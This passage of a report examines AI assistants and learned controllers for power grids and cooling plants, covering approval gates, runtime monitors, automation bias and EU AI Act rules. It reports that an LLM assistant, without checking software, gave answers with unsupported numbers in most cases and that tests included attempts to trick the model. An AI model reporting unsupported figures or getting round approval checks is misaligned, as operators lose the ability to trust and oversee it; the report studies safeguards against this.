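| Now | 540 MW | 380 MW |
| Move 100 MW from P to Q | 500 MW | 410 MW |
| Move 100 MW from P to R | 490 MW | 390 MW |

The second plan keeps both lines within their limits. The software must then repeat the contingency analysis to check that the grid would still meet the N-1 rule. Khuhro describes a PNNL design whose agent follows similar steps. It looks for overloads and voltage problems, finds the paths along which power could move, checks what the generators can do, and repeats the contingency analysis on its recommendation.

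The operator sees the plan, the power flows before and after it, and the procedure, then accepts the plan or refuses it. If the assistant is behind a one-way gateway, the operator enters the accepted plan through SCADA.

The simulation is a good check for arithmetic errors and overlooked side effects, but it uses the same model of the grid as the assistant. If that model wrongly shows a line in service, as MISO's did in 2003, both the proposal and the check will be wrong, a common-cause failure. Like standard N-1 checks, many simulations would also miss a chain of relay trips such as the one in Spain.

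Another control room may also respond in a way that the simulation left out. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which researchers gave AI to a growing number of grid operators. The grid's overall performance began to decline because the operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, which those without it struggled to understand. This result comes from a working paper and a simulated grid, but it suggests that an operator should telephone neighbouring control rooms before carrying out an unusual plan, even one that passes every check.

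### A test of a language-model assistant on the Greek grid

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built and tested an assistant for transmission operators. It uses a store of past measurements and a simplified model of the Greek grid with 35 connection points and 46 lines.

The language model can only choose among nine tools and fill in their settings. One tool fetches measurements, for example, and another simulates the loss of a line. Ordinary software sits between the model and the tools and enforces four rules:

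- Only the nine listed tools can run.
- The model gets a limited number of steps, normally five.
- Three of the tools, which run line-outage simulations or start forecasts, need an operator's approval.
- Every number in an answer must come from a tool's result or from the settings of the request.

To enforce the last rule, the software gives each result a label, such as F1. The model writes the label in its answer, and the software replaces it with the value, unit and time. If the model writes a number of its own, the software withholds the answer and displays a plain summary of the results instead. If a simulation fails to reach a solution, the software reports the result as unavailable rather than reporting no overloads.

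Each approval covers one action with exact settings, works once, and expires after five minutes by default. The operator gives it at a separate prompt, so a "yes" typed into the chat does not count. The expiry would be useful on a live grid, where a plan can go out of date while it waits.

Mylonas and colleagues ran each of the test's 118 tasks five times, for 590 runs. Some tasks were ordinary requests for data or simulations, and others involved missing measurements, failed services, impossible dates or attempts to trick the model. The model chose the right tool and settings in 96.5% of the 310 ordinary runs, and the system completed the task correctly in 93.7% of all runs. The four rules held in every run, and also in a further study of four language models with 1,416 runs.

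A clean record does not prove that the rules can never fail. After n runs without a failure, the lowest success rate that is still consistent with the record, at 95% confidence, is

0.05^(1/n)

For 1,416 runs, the lower bound on the success rate is 99.79%, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 470. The bound applies only to this set of tasks, many of which are very similar.

Mylonas and colleagues also ran the same tasks without the checking software, then restored it and replaced the language model with a simple rule-based program.

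| | Full system | No checking software | No language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions run without approval, in 45 runs that needed it | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Answers whose numbers all had support | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 | 199 of 199 |
| Right tool chosen in ordinary runs | 96.8% | 95.2% | 77.4% |
| Ordinary tasks completed correctly | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |

The first row's result is partly built into the test, because without the checking software nothing could block a proposed action. The second row is more informative. Without the checks, the same model chose the right tool nearly as often, but most of its answers contained numbers that the results didn't support. The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds, while a typical answer took about two seconds.

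An operator would have to catch the remaining errors. In 11 of the 310 ordinary runs, the model made the wrong request. In one task it answered a question about wind power with the figure for solar. In others it used the wrong day or simulated an hour adjacent to the one the user wanted. The numbers were genuine and correctly labelled, so an operator who read the label would notice the error, but no approval prompt appeared because fetching data changes nothing. In three other runs, the model proposed to simulate the loss of one line when the user had specified two, and the approval prompt was the operator's last chance to notice.

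In the test, a script approved the proposals in place of a human operator, so the results show that the model could not get around the approval step, but not whether a person would use it well. Mylonas and colleagues plan a control-room simulation to find out whether operators notice data from the wrong source. The actions that needed approval were only simulations and forecasts, so a mistaken approval could not have moved any equipment.

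### How much safety the approving person adds

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 5% are wrong, and the operator catches 70% of the errors. The operator misses 15 of the 50 wrong recommendations, or 1.5% of the total. The utility then buys a better assistant that is wrong only 2% of the time. After months of good advice, the operator checks less carefully and catches only 30% of the errors. Out of another 1,000 recommendations, 20 are wrong and the operator misses 14 of them, or 1.4% of the total.

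share let through = share wrong × (1 − share of errors caught)

The new assistant makes 60% fewer errors, but the control room is hardly any safer. If the operator caught fewer than 25% of its errors, the control room would be less safe than it was with the old assistant. These figures are invented and are not a prediction that catch rates fall this far.

The operator will also refuse some good advice. If the operator wrongly rejects 3% of the new assistant's 980 sound recommendations, there will be 29 mistaken refusals and 6 justified ones, so only about one refusal in six is right. An operator who reviews these cases will see that overruling the assistant was usually a mistake, and may reasonably do it less often. The benefit of the 6 justified refusals could still outweigh the harm of the 29 mistaken ones if a bad action can start a blackout and a refusal causes only a few minutes' delay.

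An operator's catch rate can fall even if the operator is as careful as before. Suppose that 40 of the first assistant's 50 errors would visibly overload equipment and the other 10 are subtler, such as a plan built on a stale measurement. An operator who catches 32 of the obvious errors and 3 of the subtle ones has a catch rate of 70%. If the utility adds a simulation check that stops all 40 obvious errors, the operator still catches 3 of the remaining 10, or 30%. Seven errors now get through instead of 15, so the check is well worth having. But if the utility assumed in its safety case that the operator would still catch 70%, it would expect only three to get through.

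*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, argues that designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators must still watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare events over long periods, and the skills they need to take over fade when seldom used. Bainbridge also concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs an operator, may require the most investment in operator training.

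In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, an early kind of AI, which then failed. People who had a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do without it. Those who had kept more control lost less of that grasp, and Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to people receiving information passively instead of working with it. This is an argument for advice over full automation, but also a warning about advisory systems in which the operator only has to click "approve".

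### What experiments can show about grid operators

The evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Most of the nine tested either online workers on questions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, or experts on tasks unlike their own. The bias was much weaker in three studies that gave experts tasks close to their real work. The four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks.

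Grid operators are experts with every reason to care about the outcome, so they may not accept advice as readily as people paid by the task to answer online questions. But an operator may see hundreds of good recommendations before a bad one, and few experiments reproduce this.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials in which people made decisions with an algorithm's help. More than half were in medicine. Only 51 of the 274 dealt with the possibility that people change as they get used to the algorithm.

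Wang and Baiocchi separate the effects that a trial could measure. The *immediate effect* is the change when someone first gets the assistant. The *habituation effect* is the further change after they have used it for a while. These two add up to the total effect. The *skilling effect* is the difference between a person who has just lost the assistant and one who never had it.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that control-room decisions are scored as follows.

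| Operators | Good decisions per 100 |
|---|---|
| Never had the assistant | 90 |
| Using it for the first time | 96 |
| Using it after a year | 93 |
| Without it, after a year of using it | 85 |

The immediate effect is +6 and the habituation effect is −3, so the total effect is +3. The skilling effect is −5. A one-day trial would measure only the immediate effect. The assistant would still be worth having while it worked, but without it the operators would do worse than if they had never used it. This matters a great deal if the utility also relies on them as its fallback.

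Many trials randomize case by case, so the same person sees the algorithm's advice in some cases and not in others. Wang and Baiocchi show that this biases the results when people adapt, because someone who has come to rely on the advice also handles the unassisted cases differently. They propose giving some people the assistant throughout and others not at all, while the rest start or stop using it at different times. A utility with a dozen operators would probably have to pool its results with other companies' to learn much from such a trial.

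*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists inadequate human oversight of AI agents among the gaps that recur in power systems and three other fields. Mylonas and colleagues plan to study real users of grid assistants, as do Picault and Goubet, and these plans are a start on closing that gap.

### Ways to keep the operator's check effective

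One remedy is to have operators commit to their own judgment before they see the recommendation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants from the US Military Academy and the general public identified aircraft in ten scenarios, first alone and then with a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst. The recommendation could be right or wrong. Recording the first answer lets researchers count how often bad advice turned a right answer into a wrong one.

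In a control room, this order would also give operators regular practice at diagnosis, but it is harder to use there. An aircraft has one correct identity, while an overload may have several acceptable remedies, so the operator and the assistant can differ without either being wrong. It might be better to ask the operator only which line is the problem and which plant they would adjust first. That might take a minute, which is acceptable when the operator has 30 minutes to act. A utility could require this step for high-risk decisions and for a random sample of the rest.

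Another remedy is for a utility to occasionally show operators a recommendation it knows to be wrong, and cancel the action if they approve it. The utility would then learn how often its operators catch errors instead of assuming a rate. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them.

Planting errors in the assistant's advice to measure how often operators catch them would take a long time to give a precise answer. If operators catch 3 of 10 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If they catch 30 of 100, it narrows to between 21% and 40%, but at one planted error a week, reaching 100 would take almost two years. The planted errors also have to resemble those the assistant really makes, such as a correct figure for the wrong hour. Planting them during a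 real emergency would be reckless, so most of this testing should be done in a simulator or on quiet shifts, where operators may be more or less alert than they would be in a crisis.

The most direct remedy for lost skills is practice without the assistant. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes PNNL's training for grid operators in a simulated control room. In earlier sessions with four utilities, a trainer stopped at intervals to ask operators what had changed, what state the grid was in and what would happen next, and scored their answers from 1 to 5. The researchers found that these questions missed part of the operators' thinking, which moved quickly from understanding the situation to planning a response.

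PNNL's newer training will also record which displays an operator opens after an event, and compare them with the best sequence. One of its measures is

content accuracy = steps in common ÷ (steps in common + extra steps + missing steps)

If the best response uses five displays, and an operator opens four of them plus one that doesn't help, the score is 4 ÷ (4 + 1 + 1), or 67%. A second score measures whether the operator opened those four in the right order. A utility could test operators before it introduces an assistant and again a year later, with the assistant switched off. A drop in scores would show that operators were forgetting where to look before an emergency revealed it. Fallon's slides describe the method but do not report whether the training prevents skill loss, so the case for practice still rests largely on Bainbridge's reasoning and on the common experience that unused skills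 fade.

The assistant can also attach an uncertainty estimate to each recommendation, so that operators know which ones to check most closely. Suppose the assistant with 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations marks 100 recommendations as doubtful, and these contain 11 of the errors. The operator checks these closely and catches 8 of the 11 errors, but catches only 1 of the 9 errors among the other 900. In total, 11 errors get through, compared with 14 when the operator gave every recommendation the same light check.

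The improvement depends on the assistant's confidence estimates being accurate. Answers given with 90% confidence should be right nine times in ten, but rare emergencies provide too few past cases to test this. Fallon describes training that would help operators judge for themselves, in which they study examples that a model classified correctly and incorrectly and look for patterns in the mistakes.

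Designers often propose adding explanations too. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), which is about ships' bridges, describes the aim as getting operators to rely on automation when appropriate and remain willing to override it when not. A fluent explanation can work against this by making a bad recommendation more convincing. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish stories that merely justify an output from explanations that give people evidence they can test. "Line B will reach 390 MW" is the second kind, because the operator can check it with the control room's own tools.

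In the example, 11 errors got through even with accurate warnings of doubt, and the assistant had presented 8 of them with confidence. A utility most needs to plant this kind of error in its tests.

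## AI in direct control within fixed limits, from Google's data-centre cooling to grids

The AI assistants in grid control rooms only give advice, and a person takes every action. Google first used AI the same way to cool its data centres, but changed this within about two years because its operators found that carrying out the AI's advice took too much work. The AI then adjusted the cooling equipment itself, within limits the operators set. Cooling a building is much easier than running a grid, but Google's system shows how direct control can work and what safeguards it needs.

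### From advice to direct control

Data centres use pumps, chillers and cooling towers to remove the heat their servers give off. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in 2016 that it had trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict how efficiently a data centre would run. Other networks predicted the centre's temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could avoid recommending settings that would break an operating limit. Staff vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

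The staff learned some useful things from the AI's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment instead of less. But they told the developers that the recommendations needed too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

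The direct-control version took a new snapshot of the plant every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If a person had spent three minutes approving each set of instructions, one data centre would have needed more than 14 hours of checking a day. Few people could have stayed attentive that long, so the approval would probably have become a formality.

In each cycle, the software evaluated a huge number of possible actions and discarded those whose effects it could not predict with confidence. It checked the rest against the operators' list of limits and chose the action it predicted would use the least energy. The software ran in the cloud and sent its instructions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits before carrying them out.

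If the AI broke a limit, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI mode at any time, and the plant then returned gradually to its ordinary rules to prevent sudden changes. Their role had changed from approving the AI's actions ("in the loop") to supervising it ("on the loop"). Google also kept the AI within a narrower range than it might have used, and accepted smaller energy savings as a result.

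### How much energy it saved

DeepMind's test of the 2016 version on a live data centre cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The same test cut the building's energy *overhead*, meaning everything it uses beyond the computing equipment itself, by 15%. The industry measures this with power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total energy used by the building ÷ energy used by the computing equipment

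A data centre with a PUE of 1.12 uses 12 units of electricity on overhead for every 100 units on computing. Cutting the overhead by 15% saves 1.8 units out of 112, or about 1.6% of the building's electricity. That is far less than 40%, though still worth a lot to a company of Google's size.

Gamble and Gao reported that direct control improved cooling efficiency by 12% at launch and by around 30% nine months later, compared with the data centres' record before AI control. Weather, computing load and equipment can change in that time, so a comparison with the past is fairly weak evidence. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the 40% claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says the 40% figure is still the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that reported savings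 may be a poor guide to what other operators could achieve.

A later trial by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a building-controls supplier, provides better evidence. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests at a university's cooling plant and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, control usually alternated daily between the AI and Trane's rule-based controller. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. Under the AI, the cooling system used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the complex, although engineers had tuned the rule-based controller before the test.

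These results are probably a better guide than Google's figures to what another owner could expect, though they come from different buildings and so do not show that Google's figures were wrong. The AI saved most when the weather was cool and demand was low, and had less to improve when the equipment was running close to its maximum. If grids behave similarly, a learned controller will save money on ordinary days but help less during an emergency, when nearly everything is already in use.

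### Why the limits were hard to write down

Trane's cooling plants had two kinds of limits. Some applied to the settings the AI could choose, such as the temperature target for a chiller. Others applied to the readings those settings would produce, such as the temperature of the water reaching the building. The AI could always obey the limits on settings, but it had to predict whether a setting would break a limit on readings.

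Every five minutes, the software sampled about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Several neural networks, which differed slightly in their training, predicted the effects of each, and the spread of their answers served as a measure of uncertainty. The software kept a combination only if

predicted reading + α × uncertainty ≤ limit

where α sets how cautious the software is. Suppose α is 1, the water must stay at or below 7.0 °C, and two combinations are available. The first should give 6.6 °C with an uncertainty of 0.1 and use 400 kW. The second should give 6.8 °C with an uncertainty of 0.3 and use only 380 kW. The cautious estimate for the second is 7.1 °C, so the software rejects it and uses the first, at a cost of 20 kW.

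The AI had to respect 59 limits on settings and 24 on readings. Luo and colleagues found that building managers could easily recognise a violation but found it very hard to list every limit in advance in a form software could use. When the limits conflicted and left no permitted action, the AI handed control back to the plant's ordinary rules, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The AI and the rule-based controller occasionally broke limits on readings, at similar rates. Some of those limits were too tight, and the researchers worked with Trane to correct them.

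Past data caused another problem, because the old controller followed fixed rules and had used many of the same settings throughout. The neural networks therefore often learned to predict from the weather and other conditions alone. They could predict the old data well and still be useless for choosing settings. A neural network trained on grid records might have the same weakness, because operators usually follow standard procedures.

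The researchers got better data by letting the AI control the plant and occasionally try actions whose effects were uncertain. An owner can tolerate this in a building where a poor choice makes a few rooms slightly warm. Grid operators would want nearly all such experiments run in a simulator, and the AI would then learn from any errors in the simulator.

### What has happened since

The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners of the corporate* (2022) reported that DeepMind's algorithms were still adjusting Google's data centres, and that Google had begun offering a similar service to its cloud customers. Jim Gao, who co-wrote Google's 2018 announcement, now leads Phaidra, a company that uses AI to run data-centre cooling. GeekWire reports that Phaidra has raised $120 million.

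Research has continued, with varied results. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14% to 21% from a learned controller in a working data centre. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, report savings of up to 4.09% on a real cooling system, and say the use of such controllers in production-scale data centres is still at an early stage. Their platform tests each control policy in a simulated copy of the plant and has an expert verify it, which restores some of the human checking that Google removed.

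Most data-centre operators remain wary of AI control. In Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, as Dubie reports for Network World, 31% trusted AI to control equipment settings and only 16% were comfortable with it changing configurations automatically. The previous year's figures were similar, at about one in three and 14%, according to IEEE Spectrum. The surveys measure confidence rather than how well the technology works, but they suggest that Google's example has not persuaded most of the industry, even for cooling.

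### Handing over while there is still time

The *Simplex architecture*, also called *runtime assurance*, is a general design for using a controller that engineers cannot fully verify. A learned controller proposes actions, and a monitor simple enough to check thoroughly tests whether the system could still return to safety in the worst case after the next action. If it could not, a simple controller with well-understood rules takes over.

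Checking that everything is within limits now is not enough, because the plain controller needs time to work. Suppose a line's loading, as a percentage of its rating, can rise by at most 3 points in one step of the control cycle. The plain controller needs two steps to take effect. If the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge for one more step, the loading could rise by 3 points before the next check. If the plain controller then takes over, the loading could rise by another 6 points before it responds. The learned controller may therefore keep control only up to 91%, because

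91 + 3 + 6 = 100

At 92%, the worst case would be 101%, so the monitor has to hand over immediately. In general:

highest loading under learned control = 100 − worst rise per step × (1 + steps the plain controller needs)

| Case | Worst rise per step | Steps the plain controller needs | Highest loading under learned control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 points | 2 | 91% |
| Faster plain controller | 3 points | 1 | 94% |
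| Smaller changes allowed per step | 2 points | 2 | 94% |
| Less predictable demand | 5 points | 2 | 85% |

The original example leaves 9% of the line's capacity unused for safety, which is 90 MW on a 1,000 MW line. A faster plain controller would reduce this margin, but a smarter learned controller would not, because the monitor is designed to guard against the worst action the learned controller could take. The design could still improve on current practice, for instance if human operators now have to keep the line below 85% because they react more slowly.

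This design is attractive to a regulator because engineers need to prove only that the monitor and the plain controller work, and can treat the neural network as untrustworthy. But the proof depends on the assumed figures. If the loading can actually rise by 4 points a step, a line at 91% could reach 103%. The sudden loss of a neighbouring line could add 20 points at once. To keep the line within 100% after such a loss, the learned controller would have to hand over at 71%, although a higher emergency rating would recover some of the lost capacity.

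The monitor also needs correct readings, preferably from sensors that the learned controller does not use. Handing control back needs a margin as well. If the plain controller gave up control as soon as the loading fell to 91%, the two controllers might swap every few minutes. Returning control at, say, 85% would prevent this.

Google's system has similar parts, including a local check, ordinary rules as a backup and an automatic handover. Gamble and Gao describe checks that actions stay within limits, but no calculation of whether the plant could recover from those actions. Such a calculation matters less for cooling, because a building's temperature usually changes slowly compared with the speed of its controls.

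Dalrymple, who directs the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, proposes a more ambitious safeguard in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025). Engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and its safety requirements, and the AI would have to supply a proof that its controller would meet those requirements under every condition the model covers. A separate program would check the proof before anyone used the controller, and monitoring would then check that the real grid still matched the model. If this worked, the controller might not need as large a margin as in the line example. Dalrymple wrote in June 2025 that the mathematical languages for writing such models were still in development and that much work remained before critical infrastructure could use the method.

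### Are grids becoming too fast and complex for people?

Researchers at the French grid operator RTE, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and elsewhere warned that renewable energy, electric vehicles and customers' own generators would make grids too complex and fast-moving for human operators to manage without help from AI (Behr, 2021, *Wanted*). More recently, Khuhro quotes EPRI's Vikas Singhvi as saying that operators have more data and scenarios to consider, often with less experience of unfamiliar conditions.

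Dalrymple also argues that AI might make the grid cheaper to run. Operators do not know exactly how close the grid is to a blackout, so they keep spare fossil-fuel plants running and waste some renewable energy. He puts the cost of balancing supply and demand in Britain at over £3 billion a year. An AI that could judge that margin more accurately might safely run the grid with less in reserve.

Speed and complexity are separate problems, though, and AI in direct control is not the obvious answer to either. When there are only seconds to act, as in Spain in 2025, automatic regulators and switches at the equipment can respond without machine learning. Much of the complexity is in planning done hours in advance. Behr describes how MISO, the grid organisation in the central United States, had to choose each day which of 6,726 generating plants to run in every hour of the next day, subject to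 about 15,000 restrictions on its lines. Its software took around two hours, and researchers were working on a replacement that would take 20 minutes or less. Faster software like this gives people more time to review a plan, and they can still make the decision themselves.

Learned control would be more useful between these extremes, when trouble develops over a minute or two and the response involves hundreds of batteries and generators. Even then, the software may not need to learn. RTE has developed automatic controllers that manage overloads within small zones of its network. They use a mathematical model of the zone to calculate which actions will keep its lines within their limits, and recalculate as conditions change. Engineers choose the model and the rules, and the controllers do not learn from data, so they are a sophisticated form of fixed automation.

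RTE and its partners run the best-known test of learned control for grids, a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. Competitors write software that has to keep a simulated grid running through emergencies, usually by training it through trial and error. The 2020 round attracted 300 contestants, and the Chinese company Baidu won. The organisers said Baidu's program handled five grid tasks at once, which they called "superhuman". But they also found that learned systems eventually failed in some emergencies that people could probably have solved, and recommended pairing the systems with human controllers. A larger round was under way in August 2021.

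Winning such a contest shows that a program can find good actions in a simulator, including combinations a person might not think of. It is much weaker evidence that the program would be safe on a real grid, where the model may be wrong and a single failure could cut off millions of people. EPRI's AI director, Jeremy Renshaw, expected widespread adoption of AI to take five to 15 years from 2021, and thought it very optimistic to expect AI to make split-second emergency decisions within five years.

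By late 2026, the assistants that grid operators had described publicly, such as CAISO's and GridOptions, still left it to a person to act. The clearest examples of learned systems acting on their own were in cooling and heating. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes deployments at Google's data centres, network sites of the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and a large commercial building in northern Europe. Google's system runs in the cloud, so many North American grid operators could not simply copy it. NLR noted in December 2025 that NERC's security rules for critical infrastructure did not allow cloud services.

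### Stating safe limits for a whole grid

One cooling plant needed 83 limits, and its managers struggled to write them down. The grid operator MISO had about 15,000 restrictions in its day-ahead market alone. A power line's thermal limit is fairly easy to state, but whether a grid will stay stable depends on which lines and generators are in service, so a safe setting may become dangerous within hours.

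Dalrymple gives "never let voltage drop below X level" as an example of a requirement that engineers could express in mathematics. They would certainly include an upper limit too. Spain's grid collapsed because voltage rose too high, and some power plants there disconnected at voltages below the legal threshold. An AI working from the official figures would have overestimated how far voltage could rise before plants disconnected, and a proof based on those figures would have had the same flaw. Monitoring might have revealed the discrepancy, but only if somebody had measured the relays' real behaviour before they tripped.

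In RTO Insider, Knuckey makes a different objection, that the industry risks "importing stochastic behavior into systems designed for determinism" (*stochastic* means partly random). This is a fair concern about language models and about controllers that experiment as they learn. It is less of a problem for a neural network that has stopped learning, which can be set up to always give the same output for the same input. That output may still be wrong, but a monitor that assumes the worst case would protect the grid whether or not the error was random.

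### When many controllers share one grid

A controller that is safe by itself may cause trouble when others respond to it. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied this in simulations for the research organisation RAND, in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. The "operators" in their model are companies that generate power and companies that buy it for groups of customers, not control-room staff. Each tries to maximise its own payoff, and all lose when supply and demand do not match.

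At each step the model picks one operator at random and lets it choose a new level of generation or consumption. The operator usually picks a good option but occasionally a bad one, with

probability of an action ∝ exp(T × its payoff)

where a higher T means fewer bad choices. Suppose T is 1 and there are only two actions, with payoffs of 5 and 0. The operator chooses the worse action with a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁵), or about 0.7%. Over 1,000 steps, that makes about seven bad choices.

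Tapia and colleagues gave an AI advantage to increasing numbers of operators, with 50 runs of 1,000 steps for each setting. They tested four advantages separately: a wider choice of actions, faster decisions, more reliable communications, and a greater tendency to pick the best action. Only the wider choice worsened the grid's performance. It let operators consider every possible action, while the others could consider only small changes to what they were already doing.

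| Operators with a wider choice of actions | What usually happened to the overall score (best possible: about 0) |
|---|---|
| One generator and one buyer | Slow improvement to about −15,000 |
| Three of each | Faster improvement to about −16,000, fairly stable |
| Ten or twelve of each | Fast improvement, but more runs later fell towards −4.5 million |
| None; every operator limited to small changes | Stable at about −970,000 |

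The paper gives conflicting accounts of what happened with six operators of each kind. It attributes the falls to operators with a wide choice, who can make large mistakes that the next operator may be unable to correct. Operators limited to small changes make only small mistakes, and they acted as a buffer for the rest. RAND's popular summary instead attributes the falls to confusion among the operators without AI, but the working paper's model does not represent confusion.

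The simulations contain no AI. The "AI" operators follow the rules of an earlier model, and the researchers restricted the other operators, so the simulations tested the effect of how far an operator could move in one step. They also leave out overloaded lines and cascading failures. The researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier model's results, and the paper had not been peer-reviewed. It is therefore weak evidence that AI would destabilise a real grid, but it illustrates how large, fast changes by many independent controllers could.

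Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight or keeping AI away from critical positions, and suggest that rules could restrict its range of actions. Their model supports such restrictions but did not test human oversight. Limiting the size of each change would also help a Simplex monitor. In the line example, reducing the worst rise from 3 points to 2 let the learned controller keep control up to 94%.

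### Starting with buildings

A grid could benefit from AI control without letting AI operate high-voltage equipment. In another study in RAND's summary, researchers modelled a very cold week in Europe with AI automatically adjusting the heating and cooling of commercial buildings. In the model, energy reserves more than doubled and average costs fell by around 10%. Similar control of wind-farm turbines saved almost nothing.

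This is close to what Luo and colleagues tested. A building can fall back on its ordinary controls, and a mistake in one building barely affects the grid. The danger is that many buildings may use the same software. If 100,000 of them each turned up their heating by 5 kW at the same moment, perhaps because the price had just fallen, demand would jump by 500 MW, even though each building had stayed within its own limits. That is nearly as much as the grid lost when the generating unit on Lake Erie shut down in 2003. A simple rule outside the AI could make every building wait a random time of up to ten minutes before a large change. Demand would then rise by about 50 MW a minute, which would give the grid's ordinary controls time to follow.

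## The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight in electricity supply

So far, grid operators have mostly decided for themselves how much authority to give AI. In the European Union, the AI Act, a 2024 law on the sale and use of AI systems, will start to limit that choice on 2 December 2027. It requires human oversight of some AI in electricity supply, but not a person's approval for every action, and many grid systems will probably fall outside it.

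### When AI on a grid counts as high-risk

The oversight rules apply only to *high-risk* systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and its entry for electricity covers AI intended as a "safety component" in managing and operating the supply.

The EU amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the new text. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure would endanger them, even if nobody sold it as a safety device. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of software that helps a household gas appliance burn fuel efficiently, because a fault could cause a fire or produce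 carbon monoxide.

The Act covers only systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. It therefore excludes relays that follow a preset rule, although badly set relays helped bring down the Spanish grid.

The test for infrastructure is narrower in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). To be high-risk, the AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and software that only informs, supports or optimises does not count. The company using it must also be a *critical entity*, meaning one that its government has formally identified under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at another. Vendors may not know which utilities are critical entities, because utilities need not tell them, though utilities can require compliance by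 contract. The entry also excludes AI in nuclear energy production, apart from a plant's ordinary electrical equipment.

An AI monitor that is isolated from the controls could still be classed as high-risk under the draft, because detecting situations that may lead directly to physical harm can be a safety function. Requiring a person to approve the AI's output does not change the classification, which depends on what the system is for.

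A system on the Annex III list can still be exempt from high-risk classification under Article 6(3) if it has little influence on the decision and does one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect departures from past patterns of decisions, or do preparatory work such as indexing and searching. The vendor assesses this itself, but has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

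The European Commission wants these exemptions read narrowly too. Ranking or scoring information is more than a procedural task, and recommending a specific action is more than preparation. Software that finds mistakes in an operator's finished switching plan might be exempt, but not if it replaces the plan with a substantially different one. This gives vendors a reason to have the operator decide first. The draft treats agents that work together as one system, so vendors cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into several harmless-looking agents.

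### A forecast, an alarm ranker and a switching controller

| System | Is it high-risk? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of electricity demand | Almost certainly not | Other systems handle safety |
| Assistant that ranks alarms | Unclear | How far operators depend on it |
| Controller that switches lines | Probably, at a critical entity | Whether its purpose is safety or lower costs |

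The forecast is the easiest case because the draft guidelines list it as outside the rules. They also exclude a forecast of imbalances over the next 15 minutes because they consider its link to any harm indirect, though they note that its errors could affect grid stability.

The alarm ranker is harder to classify. The European Commission's web page *Critical Infrastructure*, which repeats the draft's examples, lists AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns as high-risk. It lists AI that warns the control centre of an impending outage as not high-risk, because the warning is one precaution among several and the operator decides what to do. A single product could fit both descriptions. The second example also seems hard to reconcile with the principle that human involvement does not affect the classification.

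Asking what happens if the AI fails may reconcile the examples. If operators can still see every alarm in its original order, the ranker is an extra aid. The case for calling it a safety component is much stronger if it hides most alarms or the control room has come to rely on it. The exemption for procedural tasks would not cover such a ranker, because ranking alarms is more than a procedural task.

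The Commission points out that a false outage warning would not cause an outage, but it does not consider a missing warning. This is a more serious weakness in its reasoning, because missing warnings at FirstEnergy contributed to the 2003 blackout.

A controller that switches lines to prevent dangerous overloads would probably be high-risk. The nearest example in the draft is from road traffic, where AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk but a platform that only analyses traffic is not. The exemptions would be unlikely to apply to a controller that makes the decision itself.

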